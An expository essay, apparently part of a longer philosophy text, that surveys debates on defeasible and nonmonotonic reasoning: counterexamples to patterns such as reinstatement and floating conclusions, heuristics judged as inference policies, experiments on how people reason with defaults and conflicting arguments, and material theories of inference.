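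A fair counterexample has to show that someone who knew the premises, and nothing else that mattered, should withhold the conclusion. Readers find it hard to set aside what else they know. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, you will be happy if you marry Ann and happy if you marry Nancy. Will you be happy if you marry both? The natural answer is no, but only because we know about bigamy, which the premises don't mention. One way to check this is to keep the form and change the subject. If you would enjoy visiting Ann and would enjoy visiting Nancy, there is little reason to doubt that you would enjoy visiting both.

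This check helps less with Horty's two spies, because their reports contradict each other whatever they are about, and the contradiction is part of the premises.

### Prakken's test

Prakken proposes using intuitions about examples to start an investigation, not to settle it. When we meet an apparent counterexample, we should ask whether it depends on unstated information. If it doesn't, we should ask whether it reflects a general pattern we could express in a richer language.

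Prakken treats Carol's case as one of suppressed information. The cases of the spies and of Jeff at Microsoft led him instead to enrich the language with his rule about contradictory sources and with exception clauses.

Prakken does not say what follows if we find neither a suppressed fact nor a missing pattern. Presumably the example then counts against the pattern of inference. He is more confident about reinstatement than about floating conclusions, the two patterns that Horty attacked, and concludes that nonmonotonic logics should accept "at least reinstatement and perhaps also floating conclusions".

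### Whose intuitions count?

Prakken had a further reason not to let intuitions decide, taken from Veltman's *Logics for Conditionals* (1985). Logicians often test a theory by comparing it with what competent speakers say about particular arguments. Speakers who have studied logic are unreliable for this purpose, because their training has changed their judgments. Untrained speakers are impartial but can be mistaken, and we need some logic to decide which of them are incompetent. Some untrained speakers also start to theorize when an example puzzles them, and Veltman compares them to a telescope that shows what it thinks ought to be there when it can't make something out.

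Veltman also describes a puzzle in which people's judgments conflict with modus tollens, the rule that leads from "if p, then q" and "not q" to "not p". Someone has put a red, a blue and a yellow marble into two boxes, with at least one marble in each. We should reject the claim that if box 2 holds the blue marble, then box 1 holds the yellow one, because the yellow marble could be in box 2 as well if the red one is in box 1. So it seems that we can assert:

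*It is not the case that if box 2 holds the blue marble, then box 1 holds the yellow one.*

We should also accept the following, because otherwise box 1 would be empty:

*If box 2 holds the red marble, then if it also holds the blue one, box 1 holds the yellow one.*

By modus tollens, the red marble is not in box 2. But we can't tell where the red marble is from what we know about the marbles.

Hardly any logician responds by giving up modus tollens. Some reject one of the two premises. Others argue that the example isn't an instance of the rule, because the first premise really means "it is not *necessarily* the case that..." or because the second is really about what happens if the red and blue marbles are both in box 2. Prakken defends defeasible patterns in a similar way, so deductive and defeasible reasoning differ less in practice than the street example suggests. An example in English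 refutes a form only if we also accept a particular way of translating English into it. But a defender of a defeasible pattern, unlike a defender of modus tollens, can also accept the translation and argue that we know something more about the case.

Veltman concludes that a judgment about an argument is often the beginning of a test. We should ask the person for their reasons, explain why the theory gives a different answer, and see whether either side changes its mind. This suggests how to weigh Horty's examples. Someone who says only that the yacht buyer shouldn't count on the money has given us little to examine. If they add that whatever misled one sibling may have misled the other, we can check that reason against the facts of the case and look for it in other cases.

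Schuster and colleagues share these doubts but think that a theory should not contradict every widely held judgment. Prakken also needs intuitions, because his example of the three witnesses supports reinstatement only if we agree that it is reasonable to believe John.

### Could anything refute a pattern?

If a defender can always find a suppressed fact or a missing clause, then seemingly no pattern could fail. Suppose someone proposes that when two equally strong arguments conflict, we should accept the one we thought of first. We object that a person who thought of Nixon's religion before his party would conclude that he was a pacifist. The defender answers that we are relying on a suppressed default, that the order of our thoughts tells us nothing about politicians, and adds an exception for politicians. We then raise a case about diseases, and the defender adds another exception. No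 example refutes the rule, but eventually the exceptions determine which arguments we accept.

Horty criticized splitting the siblings' letters into separate claims as "wishful formalization." He was not criticizing Prakken, whose reply came later. But the criticism would also apply to exception clauses if we chose them to get the answer we wanted.

Horty does not object to splitting statements for other reasons. In a footnote he imagines that his brother asserts, in one sentence, a false mathematical statement and something sensible. Suppose the brother says that 91 is a prime number and that dinner is at eight. If our default is to believe the whole statement when we consistently can, the mistake about 91 blocks it, and we learn nothing about dinner. If we split the statement, we reject only the claim about 91 and can still believe that dinner is at eight. Someone who always splits testimony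 for this reason is not thinking wishfully, even if the policy happens to give the answer they want about the yacht.

Schuster and colleagues object that appealing to hidden defaults only replaces the question of why we reject a conclusion with the question of why we feel that a default is missing. Their own proposal partly answers the second question, because plausible compromises and discredited sources make a default seem to be missing. They quote a similar idea from Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2011), where he considers that floating conclusions may be acceptable in general but blocked in cases like the yacht by features "not yet captured in our formal representations". This is close to Prakken's 2002 view.

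Prakken answers the charge of tinkering by demanding general principles, which commit us before we know whether we will like the answer. Suppose we have adopted Pollock's rule for statistical defaults, and we learn that most people in a town vote but most students there do not. If we are asked whether a student there votes, we must ignore the figure for the whole town. We can then check whether the principle works well in new cases.

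We are then testing a package of a pattern of inference and some principles for representing cases. Veltman notes that a defender of testing logics against speakers' judgments could cite the philosophers of science Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, who held that physicists also need auxiliary theories to test a theory. A package can fail even if we could still save any single part of it. The case of the two pedestrians who disagreed about a digit on a number plate counts against Prakken's package, because under his rule about contradictory witnesses we would have to ignore everything they both said about the car.

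A package of principles may give the right answers to familiar examples and still be poor. The computer scientist Gerard Vreeswijk proved that for any finite list of examples with stipulated answers that don't interfere with each other, some defeasible logic gives all of those answers. A case that nobody had in mind when choosing the principles is a more informative test.

### What counts against a heuristic?

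Prakken says that single counterexamples do not invalidate heuristics, but he doesn't say what would. Lehner (2013), in *Inference Policies*, distinguishes a theory of inference from a policy for drawing inferences in a particular domain. Suppose we are designing a system that advises a decision maker using two experts' opinions. Both experts are reliable, in the sense that about 80% of the statements they believe to degree 0.8 are true, and likewise for other degrees. The first expert's judgments are usually more extreme. We don't know how much of their information the experts share, and we want the system to be reliable in the same sense. One policy that achieves this is to ignore the second expert.

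Relying on the first expert and ignoring the second is bad as a theory of evidence, because it leaves out obviously useful information. We chose this policy because we did not know how to combine the two opinions and keep the system reliable. We knew then that the second expert would sometimes be right and the first wrong, so a critic who reports one such case tells us nothing new.

A critic of relying on a defeasible pattern would have to show that it fails too often. Suppose we claim that a pattern is right 95% of the time in a certain class of situations. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 uses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so one failure is no surprise. The chance of five or more is about 1 in 400, so five failures would give us good reason to reject the claim. We can therefore refute such a pattern, provided its defender says where it is supposed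 to work and how well.

The 20 uses must not be chosen because the rule failed in them. Philosophers look for failures, so we can't infer from their examples how common failures are. But an example can still seriously undermine a rule by drawing attention to a whole class of problem cases. In the invented figures for Microsoft, the company-wide default is wrong about everyone in department X, including Jeff. The yacht story likewise drew attention to cases in which one cause may have misled both sources. The rule's defender can't dismiss such a counterexample as the occasional error that any heuristic makes.

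Even if we know how often a rule fails, we may want to keep it because the alternatives may be worse. Which alternative is better can depend on the standard we use. Lehner describes a system that has a probability of 0.8 for statement *a* and 0.6 for statement *b*, but no information about how they are related. Reporting those two figures gives an expected squared error of 0.40 for the two statements together, the lowest possible, while reporting 0.5 for both gives 0.50.

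But suppose users may also ask about compound statements such as "*a* or *b*", and we can't predict which. The second policy treats the four combinations of truth and falsity for *a* and *b* as equally likely. Counting equivalent statements once, six statements are true in exactly two of the four combinations, so the system believes each to degree 0.5. Exactly three of the six are true, whichever combination is the actual one. The policy is reliable in the same way for its other degrees of belief, while the more accurate policy has no such guarantee. A critic who calls either policy wrong therefore has to say what the system is for.

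### The same heuristic in different surroundings

Swartz (1993), in *Getting from P to Q*, reports an informal experiment with an introductory philosophy class. A tree loses twice as many leaves each day as the day before, and it is bare after 20 days. When had it lost half its leaves? Of the 66 students who offered an answer and had not seen the puzzle before, 37 said day 19. They typically reasoned that if the loss doubles every day, the tree must have lost half its leaves by the day before the last.

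That is wrong because the daily loss doubles, not the total. If one leaf falls on the first day, 524,287 have fallen by the end of day 19 and 1,048,575 by the end of day 20. Half of the total is 524,287.5, so the tree passes the halfway point on day 20. None of the students got this right.

Swartz then describes a silo that takes 20 hours to fill, with the total amount of grain doubling every hour. The students' reasoning gives the correct answer, that the silo is half full after 19 hours. Swartz would be inclined to say that someone who reasoned this way knew the answer, even after finding out how they had reached it. That seems too generous if the person can't tell the silo problem from the tree problem, since they were right only because of the puzzle they happened to get. It seems fair if they work with silos and never meet the other kind of problem.

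The tree is also a good example of an error that is harmless in practice. The students' answer is off by half a leaf in a million, which matters in a logic puzzle but not in gardening.

Swartz uses another example to show that deductive validity does not guarantee knowledge. Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when he wrote, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it is true in every possible situation, so every argument that concludes it is deductively valid, including "The piano is out of tune, so Goldbach's conjecture is true". A woman who came to believe the conjecture in this way would not know it, even if it is true and her inference therefore has no possible counterexample. So even in deductive reasoning, the absence of counterexamples does not ensure that a person reasons well.

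The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it. Lehner makes a similar point about default logics. He thinks that they leave much to be desired as theories of inference, because most of them are subject to some form of the lottery paradox. But he considers them an appropriate policy in an environment that meets three conditions:

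- Somebody has designed the cues to lead people to correct conclusions, especially where a mistake would be harmful.
- People who act on a false conclusion that could harm them find out that it was false.
- They find out in time to change course.

A railway station meets these conditions fairly well. The staff put up signs to help passengers, a passenger who ends up on the wrong platform can see its number, and there is usually time to walk back. So it makes sense to believe the signs without calculating how likely they are to be right. If someone receives an email that appears to come from their bank and asks for a password, the inference has the same form, from what a message says to what is true. But believing the message is a bad policy here, because a thief may have designed it to mislead and the customer may not find out until the money has gone.

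Default rules do less well in environments that weren't designed to help them. Lehner and Sadigh (2013), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, compared several rules on randomly generated problems, each with a hypothesis and a few pieces of evidence. Their default rule concluded that the hypothesis was true if at least one piece of evidence favoured it by a ratio of more than 3 to 2 and none counted against it that strongly. It concluded that the hypothesis was false in the opposite case, and otherwise drew no conclusion. They also tested the rules on inputs with random errors added.

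The table, calculated from their results, compares this rule with three others. For those three, a firm conclusion means a degree of belief above 0.89 or below 0.11. The figures are for problems with four pieces of evidence.

| Rule | Firm conclusions reached, accurate inputs | Share of them wrong, accurate inputs | Share of them wrong, noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 43% | 23% | 41% |
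| Bayes's rule, allowing for links between pieces of evidence | 54% | 13% | 34% |
| Bayes's rule, treating pieces of evidence as independent | 41% | 22% | 39% |
| Counting pros and cons, allowing for links | 11% | 6% | 29% |

With accurate inputs, the default rule does much worse than the full version of Bayes's rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence. But the full version needs 31 probabilities for four pieces of evidence and 255 for seven. The simplified version of Bayes's rule needs far fewer and does about as well as the default rule. Counting pros and cons leads to the fewest wrong conclusions, but it seldom reaches a firm conclusion. If we can't obtain the 31 probabilities and need a definite answer fairly often, these figures give us little reason to give up the default rule.

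Whether to act on the default rule's conclusions also depends on how bad a mistake would be. With accurate inputs, the rule gives about 3.3 right conclusions for every wrong one, so its conclusions are worth acting on if the loss from a mistake is less than 3.3 times the gain from a correct conclusion. With noisy inputs, the ratio falls to 1.4. Someone who would lose twice as much from a mistake as they would gain from being right should therefore use the rule with accurate inputs but not with noisy ones.

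Lehner and Sadigh also tried a stricter version, in which evidence counts only if the ratio is more than 5 to 2. With accurate inputs, the share of problems with a firm conclusion rose from 43% to 61%, and the share of those conclusions that were wrong rose from 23% to 30%. The stricter threshold also applied to contrary evidence, so weak objections no longer blocked a conclusion. They infer that default reasoning needs different thresholds for drawing a conclusion and for blocking one. A reasoner could, for instance, require strong evidence to draw a conclusion but much weaker evidence to give it up.

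## How do people judge these cases?

Horty reported that most people distrusted the conclusion about the yacht, but he admits that he had not done a formal survey. Schuster and colleagues also polled people informally. Since the early 1990s, other researchers have presented defeasible arguments to groups of people under more controlled conditions.

### Defaults and exceptions

In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems for logics of defaults, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave versions of the first four to 80 psychology students. One problem concerns two electric drills, a Craftsman and a Black & Decker. Electric drills normally go in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman is on the workbench. The accepted answer is that the Black & Decker is in the cabinet,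 because an exception to a default is no evidence about other objects.

The students answered in their own words and could say "can't tell". Overall, 58.5% of their answers applied the default. Elio and Pelletier also varied two details that, according to the logics, should make no difference. Some students learned where the exception was, while others learned only that it was not in its usual place. Each student also saw some problems that listed similarities between the two objects and some that did not.

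| What the problem says | Applied the default | Same as the exception | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exception is not in its usual place | 76% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| The same, with similarities listed | 53% | 6% | 23% | 19% |
| Where the exception is | 61% | 9% | 9% | 22% |
| The same, with similarities listed | 45% | 20% | 19% | 17% |

The students' caution may be reasonable. In another problem, two companies have submitted confidential bids, which normally stay in the department head's office. One bid is not there, and both arrived two hours after the deadline. The late arrival may explain why the first bid is somewhere else. If so, the second is probably somewhere else too, and their shared lateness is evidence that the default doesn't apply to the second bid.

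In a pilot study, however, irrelevant information also changed people's answers. Students read stories structured like this one: animals normally do not fly, birds normally do, and ostriches normally do not. About 90% concluded that birds other than ostriches fly. When the story also said that bats normally fly, only 53% did, and most of the others concluded that these birds can't fly. It is hard to see how a fact about bats could be a reason to think so.

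### Tweety without penguins

Almost anyone will say that Tweety the penguin does not fly, but they may be remembering a fact about penguins, not resolving a conflict between defaults. *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems* (Ford, 2005) describes experiments, published by Ford and Billington in 2000, that used invented plants and animals to prevent this. In one problem, they told 19 students that all zillos are small, that small plants usually grow in deserts, and that Garffi is a zillo. All 19 concluded that Garffi probably grows in a desert. In a similar problem with two defaults in a row, 17 of the 19 drew the expected conclusion. Most logicians agree on the six rules of Kraus and colleagues, but neither conclusion follows from them, since zillos might be exceptional small plants, as penguins are exceptional birds. Both conclusions follow by rational closure.

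When the defaults conflicted, the students did much worse. On problems with the same form as the penguin example, only 7 of 19 gave the answer that the specificity principle requires, and in a second study only 2 of 12 did. From interviews, Ford identified several bad reasons for their answers. Some people counted the arguments on each side, sometimes including arguments that did not exist. Some preferred whichever argument contained the word "all", or trusted the rule about the larger group. Others had forgotten a premise.

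Ford found that she could predict who would do better by asking a question about what is possible:

*Everyone who is a friend of Jim's is also a friend of Tom's, and people who are friends with Tom are usually friends with Fred. Is it possible that Fred is friends with none of Jim's friends?*

The answer is yes, because Jim's friends may be a small and unusual group among Tom's. In the same way, "all penguins are birds" and "birds usually fly" could both be true even if no penguin flies, whereas "penguins usually do not fly" is directly about penguins. In one study, 4 of 17 undergraduates and 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics answered both this question and a related one correctly. Those who did tended to conclude that the penguin does not fly.

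But instead of using the specificity principle, they compared how much each argument establishes, which can settle cases that specificity leaves open. Suppose that all zillos are shrubs, shrubs usually have thorns, and desert plants usually have none. Neither zillos nor desert plants are a subset of the other, so specificity does not tell us whether a zillo in the desert has thorns. Someone who reasons like Ford's better subjects will say it has none, because the premises don't establish that even one zillo has thorns. Ford's *Human nonmonotonic reasoning* (2005) concludes that specificity is not the paramount principle researchers had taken it to be.

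People's reasoning fits the formal patterns better when the patterns are simpler. In *Non-monotonic reasoning from an evolution-theoretic perspective*, Schurz (2005) reports an experiment in which people's intuitive reasoning agreed well with the basic patterns of Kraus and colleagues' system.

Elio and Pelletier say that "can't tell" is the preferred answer to the Nixon diamond in every nonmonotonic theory. In their pilot study, half the students chose a side instead, splitting evenly between hawk and pacifist. Pollock would call all the students who chose a side irrational. Their even split supports Horty's remark that credulous reasoners may pick different extensions.

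### Does confidence recover?

For reinstatement, the main experiment is by Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them six sets of arguments, such as this one:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
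- B: Someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

People rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they had read only A, 4.0 when they also read B, and 5.2 when they read all three. The rating regained only about two-thirds of what it had lost, whereas in Dung's theory A recovers completely. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that once people have seen one objection, they start to think of others.

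Their preliminary check suggests a simpler explanation. They asked 18 other people to rate the conclusions of the attacking arguments, such as B. The average rating was 5.1 when they saw only the attacking argument and 4.1 when they also saw C. A rating of 4 means "as false as true", so C had weakened B without refuting it. If we still half believe that the battery is new, we should be less sure that the car will halt than if nobody had mentioned a new battery.

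Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the study online and recruited 130 people for each of three experiments. In the first, the average rating of A was 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after all three arguments, so recovery was again incomplete. In the second, people saw all the arguments at once, so no objection could surprise them after they had rated A. The average rating of A was 5.12, about the same as before. In the third, people first read general statements, such as that a car's battery works if someone changed it that day. This raised their ratings of A at both the start and the end, but the gap remained. These results count against the explanation that people think of further objections when the first one appears.

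People may also have understood the examples differently from the experimenters. Rahwan and colleagues assumed that only B attacks A. But A starts from the claim that the battery is not working, and B concludes that it is, so we could equally use A against B. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed pairs of these arguments to 27 students and 14 experts on argumentation. Only 17% of the students' judgments and 44% of the experts' agreed that the attacks went one way, and most treated them as mutual. If C and B attack each other and nothing favours either, Dung's skeptical reasoner accepts none of the three arguments. People who read the arguments this way therefore had a reason, consistent with the theory, to give A a lower rating.

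In their main study, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments that people in the pilot had mostly understood as intended, and had 130 students discuss them in small groups before giving their final answers. A large majority of the 45 students who saw three arguments in a row accepted the first and third and rejected the second. Content mattered in one set of news reports, where the first argument concluded that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Only 40% accepted it, although its attacker had been defeated, and 40% rejected it. Similarly, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found that people's judgments agreed with a formal theory in most cases, and the deviations seemed to come from what people already knew about the subject.

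Horty would not object to any of these recoveries, because he rejects only direct reinstatement. In the car example, C attacks a premise of B, so the reinstatement is indirect. None of these experiments includes a case like Jeff's, in which all the premises remain true and only the final conclusions conflict.

### Accepting what the alternatives share

In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues gave 47 people sets of either three or four arguments. One set of four was about an animal called Cody:

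- A: Cody does not fly, so Cody can't escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
- D: Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

C and D contradict each other, and each defeats B, which defeats A. Every argument has a defeater, so the grounded extension is empty, and a reasoner who follows it does not accept A. But if we resolve the conflict between C and D either way, A becomes acceptable again. People's confidence in A recovered as much as it did when there was a single argument against B, whether or not they thought C or D was the better argument.

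Cramer and Guillaume tested the same structure on 60 students. Their scientific example began with an argument that amylase is an enzyme. One study then concluded that it is not, and two later studies corrected that study's mistakes but reached different conclusions about whether amylase is an active or an inactive enzyme. All the students accepted the original argument and rejected the first study's conclusion. This pattern appeared in 97.5% of the answers for an example about calculations, but only 67.5% for news reports.

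The experiments tested a different question from the informal polls, in which most people rejected conclusions like the one about the yacht. The argument that Cody can't escape by flying is in both extensions, so even a skeptic who accepts only shared arguments accepts it. Only the intermediate claim that Cody is not a bird floats. The experiments' material is also much less suspicious than Horty's. Two laboratories that disagree about whether an enzyme is active give us no reason to doubt that it is an enzyme, whereas the siblings' letters do cast doubt on the inheritance. Under Schuster and colleagues' proposal, we would also accept the conclusion about amylase.

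Elio and Pelletier asked directly about a floating conclusion in their pilot study. The students concluded that Republican Quakers are politically active, which is Lifschitz's accepted answer. In Schuster and colleagues' poll, respondents as a group decided against concluding that Nixon was politically extreme. The different wording may explain the different results, since a person with moderate views can be politically active but not extreme.

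People were more cautious when the problems became harder. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, asked 61 students to imagine searching an island for treasure. Islanders said where treasure was and which other islanders not to trust. The students were to trust everyone unless they had a good reason not to. The study used 12 sets of up to eight arguments, and the students marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided".

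The grounded extension correctly predicted 75% of the answers. A method called CF2 did equally well, and four others did worse. The two leading methods differ most clearly when arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose that Ann says Ben is a liar, Ben says Carl is, and Carl says Ann is. All three also call Dora a liar, and Dora calls Emil one. The grounded extension contains none of the five people's arguments. With CF2, we suppose in turn that each of the first three is honest. Dora is a liar in every case, so we trust Emil.

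The average combines two groups of people. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers were often inconsistent. Of the other 49 students, 22 agreed with the grounded extension whenever they answered consistently, and most of them could have done this by choosing "undecided" whenever there was any doubt. The remaining 27 followed a more demanding strategy, and CF2 predicted 80% of their answers. In the easier 2018 study, hardly anyone was as cautious as the group of 22, except about the news reports. Cramer and Guillaume think the island problems led more people to choose the simpler strategy. If so, some people gave skeptical answers to save effort, not because they thought the evidence was balanced.

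### Does the majority set the standard?

In *What should default reasoning be, by default?* (1997), Pelletier and Elio complain that researchers justify studying default reasoning by pointing to how well people do it, and then consult only their own intuitions. Pelletier and Elio think that researchers who rely on these intuitions overlook ambiguities and assume that we know what "typically" means. They regard data on human reasoning as "the very phenomena that default theories are supposed to explain". According to Ford, they hold that deductive reasoning has an external standard of correctness, but that the correct answers in default reasoning are those that ordinary people as a whole give.

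This is a form of psychologism, the doctrine that logic rests on facts about how people think. Wheeler recounts that Gottlob Frege attacked the traditional version, usually attributed to John Stuart Mill, arguing that laws describing how we think can't also prescribe how we should. Pelletier and Elio defend the doctrine only for defaults. Their case is strongest for conventions. Whether "drills normally go in the cabinet" allows an exception for a drill in use depends on what speakers mean by it, and we can find that out only by studying them.

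Ford replies that people are poor at deduction, so we should be suspicious of the claim that they are good at something similar. She also distinguishes jumping to a conclusion, which people do easily, from resolving a conflict for good reasons, which they often fail to do. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that people reason very badly about probabilities, but hardly anyone takes this as evidence against probability theory.

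We can often judge reasoning about defaults by an independent standard, just as we use probability theory to recognize those errors. A defender of Pelletier and Elio could answer that defaults have no such standard, but we can count how many birds fly, and we can check whether someone who combines two defaults has contradicted one of them. Ford's subjects who counted an argument that did not exist made a mistake by any standard, and it would still be a mistake if everyone made it.

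The experiments also make it difficult to combine psychologism with the view that defeasible patterns are valid. If a pattern is valid because of its form, it should hold equally for drills, late bids and lions, but the students' answers varied with all of these. Pelletier and Elio's view would imply that the pattern is correct only for some topics, or that its correctness is a matter of degree, and neither is what logicians have meant by validity. Their view fits better with treating the patterns as principles of acceptance, but it would make a principle good simply because people follow it. For Prakken, a heuristic has to serve its purpose, and a popular one may do that badly.

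If majority judgment is not the standard, Horty can no longer support a counterexample by reporting that most people agree with him. He needs a reason, such as that one cause may have misled both siblings. Veltman likewise wanted to ask people for their reasons. The patterns could still be valid in the sense of preferred models, because the proofs about them do not depend on what anyone believes. They could also be good heuristics, but these experiments can't settle that either. The cases were invented, so the researchers could compare people's answers only with formal theories and with other people's answers. To find out whether a heuristic is reliable, an experimenter would need cases with known outcomes, such as a record of where the people in a real workshop had left their drills.

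Experiments of this kind can still settle narrower questions. Rahwan and colleagues infer that a program built to persuade people should avoid bringing up an objection even if it can answer it, because people's confidence does not fully recover after the answer. That is useful advice for persuasion, but someone deciding whether to believe the program would be better off hearing the objection. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest a more modest role for psychology in setting standards. They think a theory of how we should argue must use concepts that come naturally to people, so that people can follow it even if they do not now.

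## How do subject matter and context change which inferences are acceptable?

In the experiments, people's answers to problems of the same form varied with the subject. Some of this variation was error, but Prakken thinks that good answers should vary too. On his view, whether we may accept a defeasible conclusion depends partly on whether our knowledge is statistical, causal, moral or legal, and partly on the setting, such as scientific research, quick everyday planning, a lawsuit or a medical treatment. We can't tell the kind of knowledge or the setting from an argument's form and the meaning of its logical terms. Prakken makes this point only briefly, and it has substance only if different kinds of knowledge work differently.

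### How reasons of different kinds interact

Suppose that 1,000 trains left a station last year and 900 of them were on time. Of the 100 that left on Sundays, only 30 were on time, so 870 of the other 900 were. Should we expect a particular Sunday train to have been on time? The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 96.7% = 90%

The overall figure combines Sunday trains with all other trains. Once we know that the train left on a Sunday, the other trains are irrelevant, so the overall figure adds nothing to the Sunday figure. This is why statistics about a narrower class override those about a wider one. The underlying principle is the requirement of total evidence, that we base a probability on everything relevant we know. Someone who ignores the day and predicts that every train is on time is right about 900 trains. Someone who predicts that Sunday trains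 are late and the others are on time is right about 70 Sunday trains and 870 others, or 940 in total.

Narrowing the class further doesn't make the overall figure apply again. If 12 of the 15 Sunday trains in December were on time, we use 80% for a Sunday train in December, not the overall 90%. The Microsoft example went wrong because a default about a wide class was reapplied in this way.

The requirement is harder to follow when data are scarce. If only four trains had ever run on a Sunday, and one of them was on time, it would be rash to rely on 25% and ignore the other trains. We may also have two classes, neither of which contains the other. Suppose 196 of 200 express trains were on time, and just four of the expresses ran on Sundays. Those four might be the ones that were late, or they might all have been on time. To settle the matter we need the figure for Sunday expresses, and if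 nobody has collected it, we have the same kind of unresolved conflict as in the Nixon diamond.

Prakken gives no example of causal knowledge, but a wet lawn provides one. If the sprinkler was on, the lawn is normally wet, and if the lawn is wet, it has normally rained. Each default may be true, but we can't join them to conclude from the sprinkler that it has rained. Judea Pearl discussed this problem in the 1980s. Ford's subjects joined two defaults of the same form about invented plants, and they were right to. We can't do the same here because the sprinkler already explains the wet lawn, so the lawn is no longer a sign of rain. We have to know what causes what to see this.

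Moral reasons also differ from statistics in that they can still count when outweighed. Clara has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way she sees a man collapse and stays to help because that matters more. The promise still counts, so she ought to phone her friend and, if a doctor takes over in time, go to lunch after all. If her friend had released her from the promise, the doctor's arrival would not oblige her to go. The overall figure for trains no longer counts, like the promise once her friend has released her, whereas Prakken suggests that reasons for severe or mild punishment only outweigh each other, as the emergency outweighs the promise.

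The friend's release also shows that "moral" is too broad a category, since some moral considerations cancel others and some only outweigh them. Whether an inference is acceptable depends on how one reason bears on another, and the subject matter is a useful but inconclusive clue to that.

Whether we should accept testimony depends largely on who is speaking. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, gives the example of Peter, a professor of economics, who says that lowering taxes increases productivity. We normally believe experts about their own subject, but writers on argumentation have drawn up six questions to ask first. The answers can defeat the argument in different ways. If Peter is not an economist, a premise is false. Disagreement from other economists is a rebutting defeater. If he has political ambitions, and people with such ambitions are usually unreliable about taxes, that is an undercutting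 defeater. These questions don't apply to the Sunday train, where the main danger is overlooking a narrower class.

### Inference licences and material inference

Toulmin complained in 1958 that logicians studied only mathematical reasoning. As Prakken summarizes him, he held that outside mathematics an argument is valid if someone has properly defended it in a dispute, and that the rules for defending it can differ between fields. In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. This inference relies on a general licence, which Toulmin calls a "warrant", that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The warrant's backing is British nationality law, and it has exceptions, for instance if both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

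Toulmin compares the licence that someone born in Bermuda will be British with two others, that a whale will be a mammal and that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The three are worded alike, but the first is backed by a statute, the second by a zoological classification and the third by a statistic. A Saudi Christian is no objection to the statistic, but a whale that turned out not to be a mammal would make zoologists revise their classification. If an official refuses to recognize someone born in Bermuda as British, either the law has an exception or the official has made a mistake. So we can't tell whether a single counterexample refutes a licence until we know what backs it.

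Around the same time, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" can be a good inference as it stands. Most logicians would call it incomplete because it leaves out the premise that streets get wet whenever it rains. Sellars called such inferences material, as opposed to formal, and thought that people who understand words like "rain" and "wet" already accept them. Schuster and colleagues note that the defeasible steps in their examples of floating conclusions could also be called material. David Hitchcock later applied a similar idea to everyday arguments. In his view, a conclusion can follow because a suitable generalization covers the step from the premises, and the generalization, like Toulmin's licence, is not itself a premise.

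John Norton, a philosopher of science, goes further and claims that no pattern of inductive inference is good everywhere. He compares two arguments:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all bismuth from some samples is very strong, but an inference of the same form about wax is weak. Norton explains that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. In *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, he contrasts induction with arithmetic, whose rules are the same whatever we are counting. Philosophers have long wanted an inductive logic of that kind, which Norton thinks was a mistake. He allows for local logics, however. For example, the probability calculus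 is the right one for a fair lottery because the facts about the lottery match the assumptions of the calculus.

Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, objects that local inductions can't be convincing unless they involve general principles. Chemists accept that elements generally have uniform melting points, but this is itself a generalization from a limited number of samples. Justifying it seems to require another principle, and then another, which is the traditional problem of induction. Worrall's solution is to do without induction and have scientists propose hypotheses, deduce predictions from them and test the predictions.

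Norton replies that the problem depends on the assumption that universal rules govern induction. We could justify such rules only by using the same rules, which is circular, or by using further rules, which need justifying too. Without universal rules, each induction relies on particular facts, and we know those facts through other inductions that rely on other facts. Chemists' confidence about elements rests partly on physics, and physicists have relied on chemistry. Norton accepts that the support is mutual, like that of the stones in an arch.

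Some critics, including Worrall, doubt that this solves the problem of induction, but the inference about bismuth is still better than the one about wax. Both sides can agree that the difference lies in what we know about the two materials. They disagree about whether this knowledge justifies the inference directly or has to be added to the argument as a premise.

### Are the facts just further premises?

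A defender of universal logic could say that the argument about bismuth is incomplete. If we add the premise that samples of an element generally have the same melting point, the argument becomes an instance of a general pattern. We can't complete the argument about wax in the same way because the corresponding premise is false. Prakken similarly wrote exception clauses into the premises, and he thinks they can express at least some of the considerations that depend on the subject.

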